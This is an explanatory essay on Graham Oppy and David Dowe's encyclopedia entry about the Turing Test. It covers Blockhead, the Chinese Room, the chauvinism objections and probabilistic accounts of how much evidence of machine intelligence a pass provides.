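# Graham Oppy and David Dowe on what the Turing Test shows about machine thought

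## What are Oppy and Dowe judging, and what do they conclude?

The Turing Test is a proposed way of finding out whether a machine can think. The mathematician Alan Turing described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A person types questions to two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing suggested that if the machine passes well enough for the human, we can take that as an answer to whether it can think. Philosophers have argued ever since about what such a success would show.

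Graham Oppy and David Dowe survey that argument in *The Turing Test*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that they first published in April 2003 and have revised several times since. Oppy is a professor of philosophy at Monash University who works mostly on the philosophy of religion. Dowe is a computer scientist at Monash who works mainly on minimum message length, an approach to statistical inference that draws on information theory. Members of the encyclopedia's editorial board referee every substantive change to its entries. Oppy and Dowe set out other people's positions and then say, often in only a sentence or two, what they think of them.

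Oppy and Dowe think that passing the test does not prove that a machine thinks, and that failing it does not prove the opposite. They hold that repeated success under demanding questioning is strong evidence of intelligence, which later results could still overturn. The entry ends with short notes on the concept of intelligence and has no concluding section, so a reader has to piece this view together from sections 1, 3.3, 4, 5 and 6.

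### The game and the forecast

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and that it would be absurd to settle it by polling people on how they use the words. He replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine from a separate room. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, and might ask, for instance, whether X plays chess. At the end, the interrogator says which is the person and which is the machine. The machine's role is to make the interrogator get this wrong, and the person's role is to help the interrogator get it right. One play of the game is called a session.

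Turing wanted typed answers so that tone of voice would not identify the respondent, but he allowed questions on almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the respondent declines, saying it could never write poetry), a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent takes about thirty seconds over the sum and, as a person might, gets it wrong by a hundred.

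Turing introduced his test with a different game, in which a man tries to pass for a woman, and asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Some scholars conclude that the machine is supposed to imitate a woman. Oppy and Dowe side with those who think it only has to pass for a human being, and that the sex of the human player does not matter.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would correctly tell machine from person at most 70 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this forecast even if interrogators identified it correctly more often than not. Turing added that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without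 expecting to be contradicted".

No program could do it by 2000. Entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, were still easy to identify as machines. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty, but Oppy and Dowe reply that Turing immediately goes on to talk about the end of the century. Turing was more cautious in a 1952 radio discussion, where he said success in the unrestricted game was at least a hundred years away.

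Oppy and Dowe don't think the missed date counts against the test, because whether a machine can reach the 70 percent mark is an empirical question, separate from the conceptual question of whether we should call it intelligent if it does. The five minutes and the 70 percent belong to Turing's forecast. In the test itself, the length of the questioning, the success rate and the number of exchanges are "adjustable parameters", so somebody who ran hour-long sessions with a stricter pass mark would still be running Turing's test. A program that reaches 70 percent after five minutes has fulfilled the forecast, but we still have to ask how much a result of that size is worth.

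Because of this flexibility, "passing" has no fixed meaning. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, describes the confusion in her encyclopedia article *The Turing Test* (2024). Turing did not set a duration or a number of games. Some commentators use the 70 percent from the forecast as a pass mark. Others want the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. Still others compare it with the man in the original game, because Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly "as often" in both. These rules can give different results. If men fool the interrogator in 40 percent of sessions and a machine does so in 35 percent, the machine reaches the mark in the forecast but fails by the other two rules. Oppy and Dowe do not choose among them. They treat success as a matter of degree, so a better result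 under harder conditions counts for more.

### Two claims that come apart

In section 3.3, Oppy and Dowe separate two claims that they think people often conflate. The Turing Test Claim is that the imitation game is a good test of intelligence, meaning that if something can pass itself off as a person under sufficiently demanding conditions, we have very good reason to think it is intelligent. The Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could pass such a test.

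The Turing Test Claim is about how much evidence of intelligence passing the test would provide, whoever or whatever passed. Turing discussed only digital computers, but Oppy and Dowe think that restriction matters to his prediction, not to the test. We would have just as much reason to think an animal, an alien or an analog computer intelligent if it passed.

René Descartes could have accepted the Turing Test Claim while rejecting the Thinking Machine Claim. He granted that a machine might utter words but denied that it could arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said in its presence, which even the dullest human being can do. In the first edition of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Turing Test* (2003), Oppy and Dowe suspect he would also have granted that only thinking things can converse in this way. If so, he would have agreed that the test was a good one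 and been confident that no machine could pass it. It is at least as easy to imagine someone who accepts the Thinking Machine Claim and rejects the Turing Test Claim, because they expect computers to pass for people, or have watched one do it, but hold that fluent talk is no evidence of thought.

The name "Thinking Machine Claim" is a little misleading, since the claim, as Oppy and Dowe state it, is only that a computer could pass the Turing Test. To conclude that such a computer thinks, one also needs the Turing Test Claim, and even the two together give only a very good reason to believe that it is intelligent.

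The distinction also shows which claim each objection targets. An argument that no computer could hold up under questioning may be sound without counting against the Turing Test Claim. Oppy and Dowe classify John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which aims to show that running a program is not enough for thought, as an objection to the Thinking Machine Claim.

### Four readings of a pass

In section 4, Oppy and Dowe consider four things that someone might mean by calling the Turing Test a good test.

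1. Passing is necessary and sufficient for intelligence, as a matter of logic. Everything that passes is intelligent and nothing that fails is. Oppy and Dowe doubt that many people have ever explicitly claimed this, and Turing did not. They discuss it because a number of the standard objections make sense only as objections to it.
2. Passing is logically sufficient, which is to say that nothing could possibly pass while lacking intelligence, though intelligent things might fail. This runs into a famous counterexample, Ned Block's imaginary Blockhead, a creature that looks up all its responses in a stored table. Oppy and Dowe take the counterexample seriously without treating it as decisive.
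3. Passing is a criterion: behaviour that justifies us in ascribing intelligence when we join it with other truths about the thing. At first they find it natural to say that, given the actual laws of nature, nothing unintelligent could pass (philosophers call such a condition nomically sufficient). Then they point to a serious gap in the argument for this and leave the gap open.
4. Passing gives probabilistic support. It raises the probability that the thing is intelligent, by more or less according to how demanding the test was, and it never amounts to proof. This is the reading they endorse, and they believe it was Turing's own.

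The third and fourth readings seem to differ in an important way, though Oppy and Dowe remark in passing that they may not. On the third, a pass settles whether the machine thinks once the right background facts are in place, whereas on the fourth a run of bad results can always reopen the question.

The rest of the verdict comes from the surrounding sections. In section 1, Oppy and Dowe dismiss the complaint that the test is unfair to intelligent things that cannot talk with us, arguing that Turing offered conversation as good evidence of intelligence, not the only evidence. Section 5 is mostly about whether the test is a sensible goal for research in artificial intelligence, and they accept it as one long-term goal among others. They also argue that to do startlingly well in the game, a machine would need a wide range of other abilities, such as simple arithmetic, a grasp of the rules of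 games and some idea of national politics. This bears directly on why success should count as evidence. In section 6, they maintain that Searle's argument, as they reconstruct it, does not by itself show that the test is bad.

Oppy and Dowe state their conclusion more strongly in some sections than in others. In section 1, they say that if a program survives questioning by informed interrogators over many trials, we have "at least prima facie reason" to think that we have met with intelligence, meaning a reason that holds unless we find evidence against it. In section 3.3 they call the reason "very good", and in section 4 they think one could be quite confident, given enough long sessions against skilled players. These statements are consistent if confidence is supposed to grow with the difficulty of the test, but Oppy and Dowe give no numbers, so readers cannot work out how many sessions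 would justify the strongest statement. They also move freely between "intelligence", "thought" and "mind", so anyone who believes that a machine could have intelligence without a mind will want a separate verdict on each.

### Proudfoot's Turing

Scholars dispute whether the probabilistic reading is Turing's own. In *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020), Proudfoot rejects two established interpretations. On the behaviourist interpretation, to think is just to behave as if one thinks. On the inductive interpretation, which she associates with the philosopher James Moor, success in the game is evidence about the machine's inner processes. Oppy and Dowe are much closer to Moor than to the behaviourists, though they criticise him for treating the test as a one-off event.

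Proudfoot starts from a report that Turing wrote in 1948, two years before his famous paper. In its last section, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that how much intelligence we see in a thing's behaviour depends on our own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. He thought two people might disagree about the same object because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour. He then described an early version of the imitation game, in which a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. The first player may find it hard to tell which opponent he is facing.

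Proudfoot concludes that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent, like the concept of red for some philosophers, who say a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she says that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in a game with no restriction on topics, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. Like Oppy and Dowe, she holds that a machine could fail the test and still think. Her best argument is that if Turing only wanted to know what the machine could do, he could have given it a set of problems to solve. Instead he hid it from the interrogator, told it to deceive, put a human rival beside it and scored the interrogator's mistakes.

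Oppy and Dowe treat a fooled interrogator as evidence of a further fact, the machine's intelligence. Proudfoot disagrees, arguing in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact for the result to be evidence of. Oppy and Dowe also give more weight to sessions with skilled interrogators, while Proudfoot's criterion calls for an average interrogator and excludes experts on machines.

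Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, is one critic of her reading. In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), he agrees that Turing's concept was response-dependent but argues that Proudfoot attributes the wrong version of the idea to him. Oppy and Dowe mention the dispute in their closing notes, where they list Wheeler, not quite accurately, as an opponent of the response-dependent reading altogether. They take no side, and most of their verdict does not require them to. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is a fact about the machine can accept what they say about the worth of a pass, whatever Turing had in mind in 1948. If Proudfoot is right, they would have to give up the claim that the test they judge is the one Turing proposed.

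## Does passing prove thought, and does failing disprove it?

Many intelligent things might do badly in the imitation game. An alien might not share our way of life, or its language might have conventions so unlike ours that its answers sounded odd even in translation. Critics call the test chauvinistic for this reason. Oppy and Dowe are willing to grant that some intelligent things couldn't talk with us, although they remark that any two intelligent agents should be able to have some sort of conversation if the translators are good enough. But the charge would count against the test only if passing were necessary for intelligence.

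Oppy and Dowe also describe an intelligent machine that would fail the test. Suppose a machine refuses on moral grounds to lie or pretend. When the interrogator asks "Are you a machine?", the human player, whose job is to help the interrogator, says no. The machine says yes, which all but identifies it. It fails because it is honest, and that is no reason to think it unintelligent.

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, developed the chauvinism charge in most detail. He argued in 1990 that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented intelligence", because nothing could pass unless it had experienced the world as we have. An interrogator could ask whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a teddy bear. French expected English speakers to reject the first and accept the second because of associations they had picked up without noticing. He also expected them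 to rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows. An interrogator might also time the answers, since people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

Oppy and Dowe doubt that these questions would work so well. The typed set-up could hide the timing, and few interrogators would think of such questions. One of them also thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it reminds him of "fugly", a word used at the university college they both attended. They add that a machine trained to use language might pick up the same associations a child does. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, went further and presented a simple algorithm that a computer without a body could use to answer French's kind of question.

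Even if French is right about how hard the test is, he has given no reason to distrust a pass, since anything with culturally oriented intelligence is intelligent. French agrees, writing in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that any machine that passed the ordinary typed test would be intelligent. He complains that the test is too hard and too centred on human beings to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general. He therefore puts more trust in a pass than Oppy and Dowe do.

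Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti take nearly the opposite view in a 2020 article on the language model GPT-3. According to Oppy and Dowe, the two hold that failing the test rules out intelligence but passing it is not enough to establish it. They also don't describe the test, on the grounds that every reader knows it. Oppy and Dowe reply drily that Floridi and Chiriatti must have a quite different test in mind. That isn't much of an argument, but the honest machine is a better objection, because it fails the test and may still be intelligent. Floridi and Chiriatti's view is easier to defend if they mean only systems built to sound human, because honesty wouldn't explain why such a system failed.

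Failing the test is some evidence against intelligence on the probabilistic reading that Oppy and Dowe favour. If a pass would raise the probability that a machine is intelligent, a failure must lower it, because the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the probability we started with. Suppose we start at 50 percent, give the machine a 10 percent chance of passing, and would move to 95 percent if it passed. A failure then lowers the probability to 45 percent. The drop is small because we already expected the machine to fail.

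### Blockhead

Ned Block makes the case against treating a pass as proof of thought. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. He imagines a team of programmers who write down every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine searches this list for a conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. Blockhead extends the same idea to a whole body and a whole life.

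1. In a test of fixed length, an interrogator can type only finitely many things.
2. A finite table could therefore hold a sensible reply for every course the conversation might take.
3. A machine that did nothing except look up those replies would pass.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
5. So it is logically possible to pass without being intelligent.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose games look brilliant until we find out how he does it.

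Oppy and Dowe see perhaps only two ways to defend logical sufficiency against the Blockhead example. One is to deny that Blockhead is possible. Since we can apparently conceive of it, the defender would have to reject the principle that whatever we can properly conceive of is possible. Oppy and Dowe note only that philosophers dispute this principle. The other is to say that Blockhead has some intelligence, because it produces the right behaviour by processing information. Up to 2008 they wrote that it was "not completely obvious" that we should deny this. They have since dropped "completely", but they still don't assert that Blockhead is intelligent, and their own verdict relies on neither reply.

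As Oppy and Dowe state it, the second reply wouldn't achieve much, because they take Turing to claim that a machine that converses with us has our kind of intelligence, and "some level of intelligence" could fall far short of that. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, gives a better argument for it in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He asks us to suppose that a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it is conscious. Programmers' tools routinely rewrite programs into longer versions that behave identically, for instance by replacing a loop with repeated copies of its instructions. Because the test lasts only an hour, enough rewriting of this kind would turn the Bertha program into a table. McDermott finds no step at which the program would stop being intelligent.

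His argument has the weakness of all arguments by small steps. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald, though no single strand makes the difference. He also assumes that a program can have a mind, which many of Block's sympathisers would deny. But his argument makes Block's fourth step less secure than the toaster remark suggests.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, whatever goes on inside it. That might defend behaviourism, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks passing proves thought, because the machine still answers as an intelligent person would without being intelligent.

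### What the laws of nature rule out

Block's machine would be enormous. He mentions an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's test. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The reply works against that claim, but Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, point out that Turing never offered a definition of thinking, so he needed only a test that works in the actual world.

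Oppy and Dowe draw the criterion reading from one interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria". On their version, a pass and the other truths about the machine must together entail that it is intelligent. Those other truths can't include "it has a mind", or anything would satisfy the definition, but they could include the laws of physics. If those laws rule out every unintelligent way of passing, then a pass together with the laws entails intelligence, which makes passing nomically sufficient for it.

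To show that physics rules out Blockhead, Oppy and Dowe quote the physicist Frank Tipler, who argues in *The Physics of Immortality* that nobody could carry out a test-passing program by hand. Tipler supposes that a brain can hold 10¹⁵ bits and a book about a million, so the program would fill more than 100 million books. We can recall any memory within about 100 seconds, so a person working the program would have to take down, look through and reshelve all the books in that time. Tipler estimates that moving them would take 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations over those 100 seconds.

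In the 2003, 2005 and 2008 editions, Oppy and Dowe said they could not see how Tipler got this figure and suggested about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, but the current text omits this doubt. Tipler's figure is roughly right if the person moves the books one at a time. Each book then has a millionth of a second to travel a metre, and 100 million half-kilogram books moving at that speed have a total kinetic energy of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules.

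The current entry also cites McDermott for a table of about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes, enough for 50 conversational exchanges. McDermott's 2013 draft gives about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, based on some 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn, though over 50 exchanges that multiplies out to nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because even the replies to the first question would not fit in the observable universe, whose volume McDermott puts at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than any particle). In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Stuart Shieber says a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

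Oppy and Dowe wrongly conflate Tipler's calculation with McDermott's. Tipler's library holds a compact program of 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Speed is the only thing that stops a person from running it by hand, and a fast computer solves that. McDermott's table is too big to store, so more speed wouldn't help. The argument against Blockhead therefore needs only McDermott's calculation. Yet Oppy and Dowe conclude from Tipler's figures that physics forbids a complete look-up tree, which the figures don't show. They then say it is "tempting" to use McDermott's figure to rule out simulation by hand, but it rules out the table instead.

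### The gap

Oppy and Dowe admit that ruling out the table still leaves a gap in this argument, because there could be other physically possible ways to produce a mere simulation of intelligence. They give no examples, but if any exist, passing the test isn't even a criterion for intelligence.

In 1981, Block had already imagined a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and so predicts what you would type. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent, because while you do philosophy, it only calculates trajectories to mimic you doing philosophy. It stores no table of replies, and because it solves the same equations repeatedly, it may be able to run for a decade on the equipment it needs for an hour. Block concedes that the particle version may be physically impossible, but thinks that a machine simulating your neurons would be closer to possible. Many people would say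 that an accurate simulation of a philosopher's neurons does think, so the example won't persuade everyone. But for those who share Block's intuition, the simulator is an unintelligent machine to which the argument about size doesn't apply.

He also suggests that a simpler machine might pass, because real people in a long test would misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. If the machine only had to do as well as most of them, it might need only a fairly small table and some tricks like those of ELIZA. That program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

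McDermott dismisses this idea. He points out that nobody has shown how tricks could greatly shrink a table of that size without solving the hard problems of how people represent knowledge and follow a conversation. If a programmer did solve those problems, "tricks" would be an odd word for the result. He is persuasive about programs like ELIZA, but a program might be compact, converse superbly and work in a way that nobody knows how to classify. We can tell from physics that such a program isn't a table, but not whether what it does instead amounts to intelligence.

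McDermott reports that Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed a partial remedy in the late 1990s. They argued that a machine taking the test should also be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. This requirement would exclude Blockhead, but not necessarily a neuron simulator. It also adds a condition on the machine's internal workings to a test that Turing based on conversation alone.

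To close the gap, we would have to show that every physically possible way of passing involves intelligence, which would require a much better account of what intelligence is. Block admits that he can't say what kind of "richness" his table lacks. Oppy and Dowe are therefore right to leave the gap open, but that means they can't claim that a pass proves intelligence, even given all of physics. How strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how easily something unintelligent could pass.

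### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese Room is also a story about running a program by hand. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. To people outside, the replies look like those of a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of it. In Oppy and Dowe's reconstruction of the argument, there is a possible world, perhaps a very remote one, where a person simulates a Chinese speaker by hand without any intelligence behind the conversation. Working by hand is just a special kind of digital computation, and no computer in the actual world differs from the hand simulation in a way that would make it more intelligent. It follows, on this argument, that no computer can be intelligent.

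Oppy and Dowe count Searle's argument as an attack on the Thinking Machine Claim alone, because the test could still be reliable even if the argument succeeds. If the laws of nature prevent computers from simulating intelligence, no computer would ever pass, and the test would never give the wrong answer about one. Searle would then have refuted only Turing's confidence that computers would succeed. To use the argument against the Turing Test Claim, Searle's supporters need some reason to think that actual computers can simulate intelligence.

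This defence was much easier to maintain when computers conversed badly. People now credit systems such as ChatGPT-4 with passing, as Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Good conversation by a computer is just the kind of reason that Oppy and Dowe said was missing. They could reply that a short chat with an untrained interrogator doesn't establish that a machine can survive demanding sessions, and ask for harder tests. But that reply gets weaker with each harder test that a computer passes.

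Passing the test can be probabilistic evidence of thought even if there are occasional false positives. But if Searle is right, every computer that passes is a false positive, and the test is worthless for the machines Turing designed it for. Oppy and Dowe observe that the general format might still work for other kinds of creature. That is true, but it would matter only if we expected to have such creatures to test.

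Oppy and Dowe would then have to show that Searle is wrong about computers, and they sketch two ways to do it. The first is to put the hand simulation inside a robot with sensors and let it update its own rules. They think it then becomes quite unclear whether anything is missing. The second is to say that real computers, unlike the room, don't rely on a giant look-up table. This reply works only if the room does rely on one, and Searle's argument is about programs in general. The first reply is more promising, but Oppy and Dowe give it a few lines and say that going further would take them out of their way.

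## How strong is the evidence from a pass?

If passing the Turing Test doesn't prove that a machine thinks, we need to know how much more confident a pass should make us. In section 4.4 of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Oppy and Dowe argue that a given level of success in the imitation game should raise our confidence in the machine's intelligence by an amount we can specify. Turing never said how much, so they call his test "greatly underspecified".

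Oppy and Dowe think Turing saw the test this way, partly because his forecast of a 70 percent identification rate is about probability. The forecast is weak evidence, because a doctor can predict that 30 percent of patients will test positive and still regard the test as conclusive. Turing's 1952 radio discussion supports their reading better. Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Turing wanted each jury to judge "quite a number of times", though his stated reason was to stop jurors from calling every contestant a machine.

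Oppy and Dowe say that the strength of the evidence depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator, the skill of the human player and the number of independent sessions. Longer questioning gives the machine more chances to make a mistake, and a skilled interrogator asks harder questions. The human player matters because the interrogator has to choose between two contestants, so a mediocre machine can win if the person gives dull or evasive answers.

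A poor interrogator may judge the machine more human than the person. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the interrogator as having expectations about what people are likely to say. The machine wins when its answers surprise the interrogator less, on average, than the human player's. For instance, an interrogator who thinks real people always make typing errors will choose a machine that makes them over a person who types carefully.

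The sessions have to be independent because a machine might otherwise win several with one trick. Shieber describes a six-line program that plays two games at once and forwards each interrogator's messages to the other, much like Block's chess player. Each interrogator has a sensible conversation with the other, so the two wins may provide no evidence that the machine thinks. Shieber adds that people who only read a transcript have less evidence than the interrogator, since they can't tell whether somebody chose the questions to suit the machine.

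Oppy and Dowe also suggest that interrogators could give probabilities instead of a verdict, such as 75 percent that A is the machine and 25 percent that B is. Suppose interrogators correctly identify two machines equally often, but are almost certain about the first and close to guessing about the second. Counting right answers would give both machines the same score, but the probabilities would show that the second came much closer to passing.

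### Winning by luck

James Moor also treats a pass as inductive evidence. He says we would have to think again if, for example, we found out that a hidden person had run the machine by remote control. Oppy and Dowe agree that new evidence can overturn a pass, but complain that Moor seems to treat the test as a one-off event.

This may be a little unfair to Moor. Proudfoot says that on Moor's reading, we needn't let one impressive game outweigh poor performances in later ones. Oppy and Dowe say something close to this. They go further than Moor mainly in tying the strength of the evidence to the number and difficulty of the sessions.

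Proudfoot also complains that, on Moor's reading, we learn nothing about intelligence from the test except that success indicates it. The same is true of Oppy and Dowe's reading. They could reply that a thermometer is useful to people who don't know what heat is. But people could check early thermometers against other signs of heat, such as melting ice, whereas there is no agreed second measure of machine thought.

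Oppy and Dowe report a 1994 objection by Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, that an unintelligent machine could quite possibly get through a single session by luck, even if the session is moderately long and the other players are fairly expert. They reply that enough long sessions with different experts make such luck as improbable as one likes.

They are right that repeated sessions can make a lucky pass very unlikely, provided that the sessions are independent. A program that wins a tenth of its sessions has about a 7 percent chance of winning at least three out of ten, but only about a one in 40 million chance of winning at least thirty out of a hundred. Luck remains possible however many sessions we run, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, but not for someone who only wants strong evidence.

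### Winning by mimicry

Oppy and Dowe give no figures for how confidence should grow, so the example below is an illustration that is not in their entry. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if the machine is intelligent ÷ probability of the result if it is not)

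Suppose an intelligent machine wins a session with probability 0.5, as it would if interrogators couldn't tell it from the human player and had to guess. (Oppy and Dowe describe a machine doing "much better than chance" over many sessions. If chance means a coin toss, that standard is too high, because the machine would have to seem more human than the people it played against.) Suppose also that an ordinary program wins with probability 0.1, and that we initially give the machine a 1 percent chance of being intelligent, or odds of 1 to 99.

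Each win then multiplies the odds by five. One win raises them to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 percent, and five straight wins raise them to 3,125 to 99, or about 97 percent. Each loss multiplies the odds by five ninths, so six straight losses after that would lower the probability to about 48 percent. As Oppy and Dowe say, confidence can therefore become high and later collapse.

So far the example has assumed that every unintelligent machine is an ordinary program. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the machine is intelligent, a 1 percent chance that it is a skilled but unintelligent mimic, and a 98 percent chance that it is an ordinary program. The mimic wins half its sessions, as the intelligent machine does.

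| Straight wins | Probability of intelligence, no mimics | Probability of intelligence, with mimics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 56% | 36% |
| 5 | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |

Repeated wins can rule out luck, but they can't change the odds between an intelligent machine and a mimic, because both are equally likely to win. If we start out thinking intelligence and mimicry equally likely, no number of wins takes the probability of intelligence past 50 percent. The limit rises to about 91 percent if we start out thinking intelligence ten times as likely as mimicry.

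Repeated wins can make us "quite confident indeed", as Oppy and Dowe put it, only if skilled mimicry was improbable from the start compared with intelligence. They have some reason to think look-up tables are improbable, but they admit that other kinds of mere simulation might be physically possible and don't say how likely those are.

Better questions can make a pass stronger evidence, but only if interrogators can find ones that a mimic answers worse than a thinker does. Suppose skilled interrogators cut the mimic's success rate to 40 percent while the intelligent machine still won half its sessions. Five straight wins would then make intelligence about 74 percent likely, and ten about 90 percent.

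The philosopher Douglas Stalker raised a similar problem for Moor in 1978. As Shieber recounts it, Stalker said the best explanation of a pass was that the machine was following a computational procedure, and Moor replied that intelligence explained it at least as well. Shieber doubts that we can judge whether a pass is better explained by intelligence or by the machine looking up replies in a table without assuming what we set out to show.

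### Catching the mimic

Shieber's own proposal comes from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover until she is convinced of some claim, with a small chance of error that she can calculate. Suppose the prover says that two huge networks have different structures, which the verifier could never check herself. She secretly picks one of them, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which network it was. He can work out the answer if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ.

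Shieber thinks we should understand the Turing Test by analogy with such proofs. The interrogator tries a random sample of all possible conversations and draws a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and that to pass it must do so in more than three quarters of the sample. Shieber shows that a machine without this capacity would pass with a probability below e^(−k/16), where *k* is the number of conversations in the sample. For 100 conversations, that is about 1 in 500. For 300, he gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million, which doesn't affect his argument.

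Shieber then adds a limit on storage, suggesting that a machine is intelligent if it has this general capacity and doesn't need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He estimates that the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, and calculates that even a machine with all of that storage could not have memorised replies to every possible conversation of about 140 words. Less than a minute of questioning is therefore enough to catch a machine that relies on memorised replies, so nobody has to open the machine to check its memory.

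Shieber's argument rules out one kind of mimic. The tiny probability of error is the chance of wrongly inferring a general capacity from a sample of conversations. Shieber assumes that a compact machine with that capacity is intelligent, and a compact mimic would be a counterexample. He says that his reply answers Block's argument but does not show that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

Shieber's limit resembles the one Dowe and Hájek proposed ten years earlier in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997). They wanted the program and its data to be small relative to how well the machine performs, as Shieber (2004) explains in the introduction to his anthology on the test.

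The reasoning is that learning and compression are closely related. A program that contains the rule for addition is far smaller than one that stores the answers to a million sums, and it can also do sums whose answers were never stored. A small program that converses well must likewise have captured many regularities in language and in the world. That makes it harder to dismiss as a mimic, but it proves the program intelligent only if capturing and using such regularities is enough for intelligence, which many of Searle's supporters would deny.

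Dowe later worked on measuring intelligence without asking whether a machine can pass for a person. In 2010 he and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, proposed an "anytime" test, which examiners could give to any kind of system and stop whenever they liked. The longer the test ran, the more accurate the score would be. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, which Dowe wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, describes the Turing Test as a comparison that uses human beings as the reference. It asks what would happen if Turing machines, Turing's abstract model of a computer, took the place of the humans.

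Oppy and Dowe mention the 2010 paper in their closing notes as an example of research they haven't covered. They don't cite Dowe's paper with Hájek, even though it addresses the gap they leave open.

Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed a different test in 2001, the Lovelace Test. To pass, a machine must produce something by a process that it can repeat, which rules out flukes. Its designer must also be unable to explain how it did so, which is supposed to rule out tricks that the designer built in. Oppy and Dowe object that the meaning of "explain" is unclear. If an explanation must cover every detail of what the program does, the test is too easy, because nobody can explain a long program that fully. If it is enough to say that the machine took some input, processed it and gave an answer, we can explain what people do in the same way, and the test would imply that nobody ever does anything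 creative.

### One ability or many?

The philosopher Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that success in the imitation game is only one example of what intelligent beings can do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. Oppy and Dowe reply that conversation draws on many abilities, and they find it "inconceivable" that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and unable to do well at any other task.

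"Inconceivable" is too strong, because Oppy and Dowe take seriously the possibility of Block's table, which could do nothing except produce typed replies. But they are right that the range of questions makes success better evidence. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a simple program that scores close to the human average on such tests. A program can do well on a standard set of puzzles with a few methods that suit them. In the imitation game, however, the interrogator can change the subject or ask about a suspicious answer, so a program with only a few methods will soon answer badly.

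Gerald Erion wanted a broader "Cartesian Test" that would also check whether a machine could solve everyday problems. Oppy and Dowe think interrogators can already find this out by asking. They can find out whether a machine knows how to change a tyre, but not whether it can actually change one, so Erion has a point about practical skills. Testing a wide range of abilities doesn't answer Gunderson's further complaint that a machine might succeed for some reason other than intelligence, which is the problem of the mimic again.

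### Should researchers aim to pass?

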